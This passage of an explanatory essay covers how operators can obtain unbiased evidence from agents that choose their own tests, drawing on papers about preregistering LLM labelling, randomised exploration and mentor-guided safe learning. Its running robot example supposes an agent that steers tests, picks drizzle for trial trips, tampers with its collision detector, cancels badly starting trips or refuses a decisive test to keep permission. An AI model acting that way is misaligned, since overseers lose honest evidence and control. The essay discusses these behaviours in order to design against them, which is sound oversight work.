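Preregistration, the scientific version of this, works best when the data don't exist yet. That is a problem for researchers who use a language model to label their data, because they can rerun it with different prompts until they get the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers finalise their method on current models, preregister it with a list of eligible model families, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

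Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which none should have been. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day had fewer calories about half the time. They tried 11 setups on 20 models and looked for those that produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. The effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In their own preregistered run, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

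The protocol removes the advantage of searching, but it doesn't make false findings rare. In the diary task, 24% of usable combinations of model and setup showed a false effect, and when a setup showed one, it did so again on the next model 27% of the time. A researcher therefore gained almost nothing by picking a setup that had worked before. But false effects still appeared about a quarter of the time, largely because a three-point shift in 100 diaries is easy to get by chance. A fair coin has a 31% chance of landing heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses.

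Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that a researcher could secretly preregister many setups and report only the one that worked. A public registry would make this harder. The equivalent for the robot is to fix its test dates a month ahead, too early for anyone to forecast the weather, and to publish the full list.

### Letting someone else choose

The operator can also let a party that gains nothing from the result choose the tests. This stops the robot from steering, whatever its motive, but leaves unused what the robot knows, such as where its wheels slipped. It also fails if the chooser does have a stake in the result, like a manager whose bonus depends on fast deliveries. A sceptic may be a better choice than a neutral party, because sceptics expect good tests to bring the robot closer to their own view, which gives them a reason to choose decisive tests.

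A random choice of what data to collect doesn't depend on which conclusion anyone prefers. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use random choice to study when AI agents benefit from extra computation, such as trying out several possible actions before choosing one. They found that extra computation often doesn't help most when the agent is uncertain, although designers usually trigger it then on the assumption that it does. On a fact-checking task, uncertainty correlated with less benefit for one model (−0.16) and more benefit for another (0.43).

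If the agent used extra computation only when it was uncertain, its data would contain too few of the cases that could prove the assumption wrong. The DIAL method therefore decides by coin flip whether to use extra computation. When it does, the system copies the situation, tries both the agent's original action and the improved one, and records which does better. A simple rule trained on these comparisons had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model.

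The exploration adds a one-time burden for each combination, and it can miss rare opportunities. In the fact-checking task, the extra computation helped mainly in the first few steps, which random flips didn't always catch. Coin flips also only help in situations the agent reaches. If the robot flipped a coin before each dry trip to decide whether to take careful measurements, it would still learn nothing about rain. It has to flip the coin to decide whether to travel in dry weather or in rain.

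### What forced exploration costs

Suppose the operator randomly assigns 5% of trips to rain, holding each one back until the next wet day. If the short cut is unsafe, it takes an average of 7 rainy trips to move from even odds to odds of 20 to 1, which means about 140 trips in total.

| Expected accidents in 140 trips | Short cut safe | Short cut unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All trips dry | 1.4 | 1.4 |
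| 5% assigned to rain | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Normal use, rain on a quarter of trips | 1.4 | 8.1 |

The rainy trips therefore add about 1.3 accidents if the short cut is unsafe and none if it is safe. Approving an unsafe short cut for normal use would add about 6.7 accidents over the same number of trips. If the short cut is safe, reaching the same odds takes about 17 rainy trips, or 340 trips in all.

The number of rainy trips also varies by chance, with about an 8% chance of three or fewer in 140. The operator can avoid this by drawing exactly seven trips from the list. The operator must also count assigned trips that the robot abandons, because otherwise the robot can cancel those that start badly.

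For the bank that learns only from the loans it grants, Yang and colleagues propose limiting exploration to reduce the bank's losses. Accepting applicants below the lending threshold at random means lending even to people who are almost certain to default, so their method also sets a floor on the scores it will accept. The floor is chosen so that the bank's current estimate of the typical defaulter's score is the median of defaulters' scores between the floor and the threshold. If defaulters' scores are spread evenly, with a typical score of 600 and a threshold of 650, the floor is 550.

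Yang and colleagues prove that this can correct the estimates when the scores have a single peak, but the bank learns nothing directly about applicants below the floor. Similarly, a robot that explored only in light rain would learn nothing directly about storms.

Randomisation is mainly a safeguard. Iqbal and Rainforth point out that it cannot reduce an experimenter's average loss, because some fixed plan always does at least as well, though it can reduce the worst-case loss when the experimenter doesn't know which rule will act on the data. An operator who could trust the robot to choose its tests would therefore have little reason to randomise.

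### Changing the decision rule

The operator can leave the robot's reward unchanged and change which test it accepts as grounds for permission. If the operator accepts only the decisive test, the chance of approving an unsafe short cut falls from 0.1 to 0, and the robot's chance of getting permission falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Suppose the operator gains 1 from approving a safe short cut and loses 4 from approving an unsafe one. The operator's expected value then rises from 0 to 0.4, so the change is worthwhile if the extra resources needed for the decisive test, compared with the slanted one, are worth less than 0.4.

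Real tests are rarely decisive. If the operator required 15 rainy trips without an accident, the robot's chance of getting permission would be about 0.37, including a 0.02 chance of getting it when the short cut was unsafe. This rule bases permission on the test results instead of the robot's credence, so the robot gains nothing by inflating its beliefs. But it still gains from passing, so it may choose drizzle for its test trips or tamper with its collision detector.

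The rule should also cover what happens after approval. At a credence of 0.85, the robot refuses a decisive test because it could lose its permission. If permission expired unless the robot took the test, it would get nothing by refusing and 0.85 on average by accepting.

### When the untried condition is too dangerous

All these remedies assume that someone can safely collect the missing data. If a single accident in the rain could kill someone, even seven trips may be too many. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the problem as a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to heaven and the other to hell, with no way back from either. In that situation, no learning method can guarantee a good result without outside help.

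Simulation can help, but a simulator trained on the agent's own data has the same gaps as that data. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied video models that predict the effects of a robot's actions in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*. Models trained on successful demonstrations often predicted success whatever action the robot was told to take. Bateman and colleagues prove that the training data limit how well any model can distinguish the effects of different actions.

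A model trained on 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes that targeted this gap followed commands for a simulated robot arm as well as one trained on 300,000 demonstrations. But collecting those episodes meant trying the unfamiliar actions. For the short cut, the operator could measure the grip of the wet surface with a towed wheel and use the figure in a physics simulation. That would be safer than sending the robot, but the simulation would miss any hazard nobody thought to include, such as a hole hidden by standing water.

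The agent can also learn from a mentor. In Plaut and colleagues' method, it asks the mentor what to do whenever a situation is unlike those it has seen. They prove that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and that the agent needs help less and less often. The guarantee assumes that what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones, and it weakens quickly as situations become more complex. Halving the largest gap the guarantee allows between agent and mentor takes 16 times as many steps if one number describes a situation, and about four million times as many if it takes ten numbers. If the mentor always avoids the short cut in rain, the robot learns to avoid it too, but doesn't learn whether it is safe.

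If neither source is good enough, the operator can send the robot by the old road when it rains instead of relying on the model. If it rains one day in four, this keeps about three-quarters of the short cut's benefit. But it requires a reliable forecast for the whole trip, because rain can start after the robot sets out.
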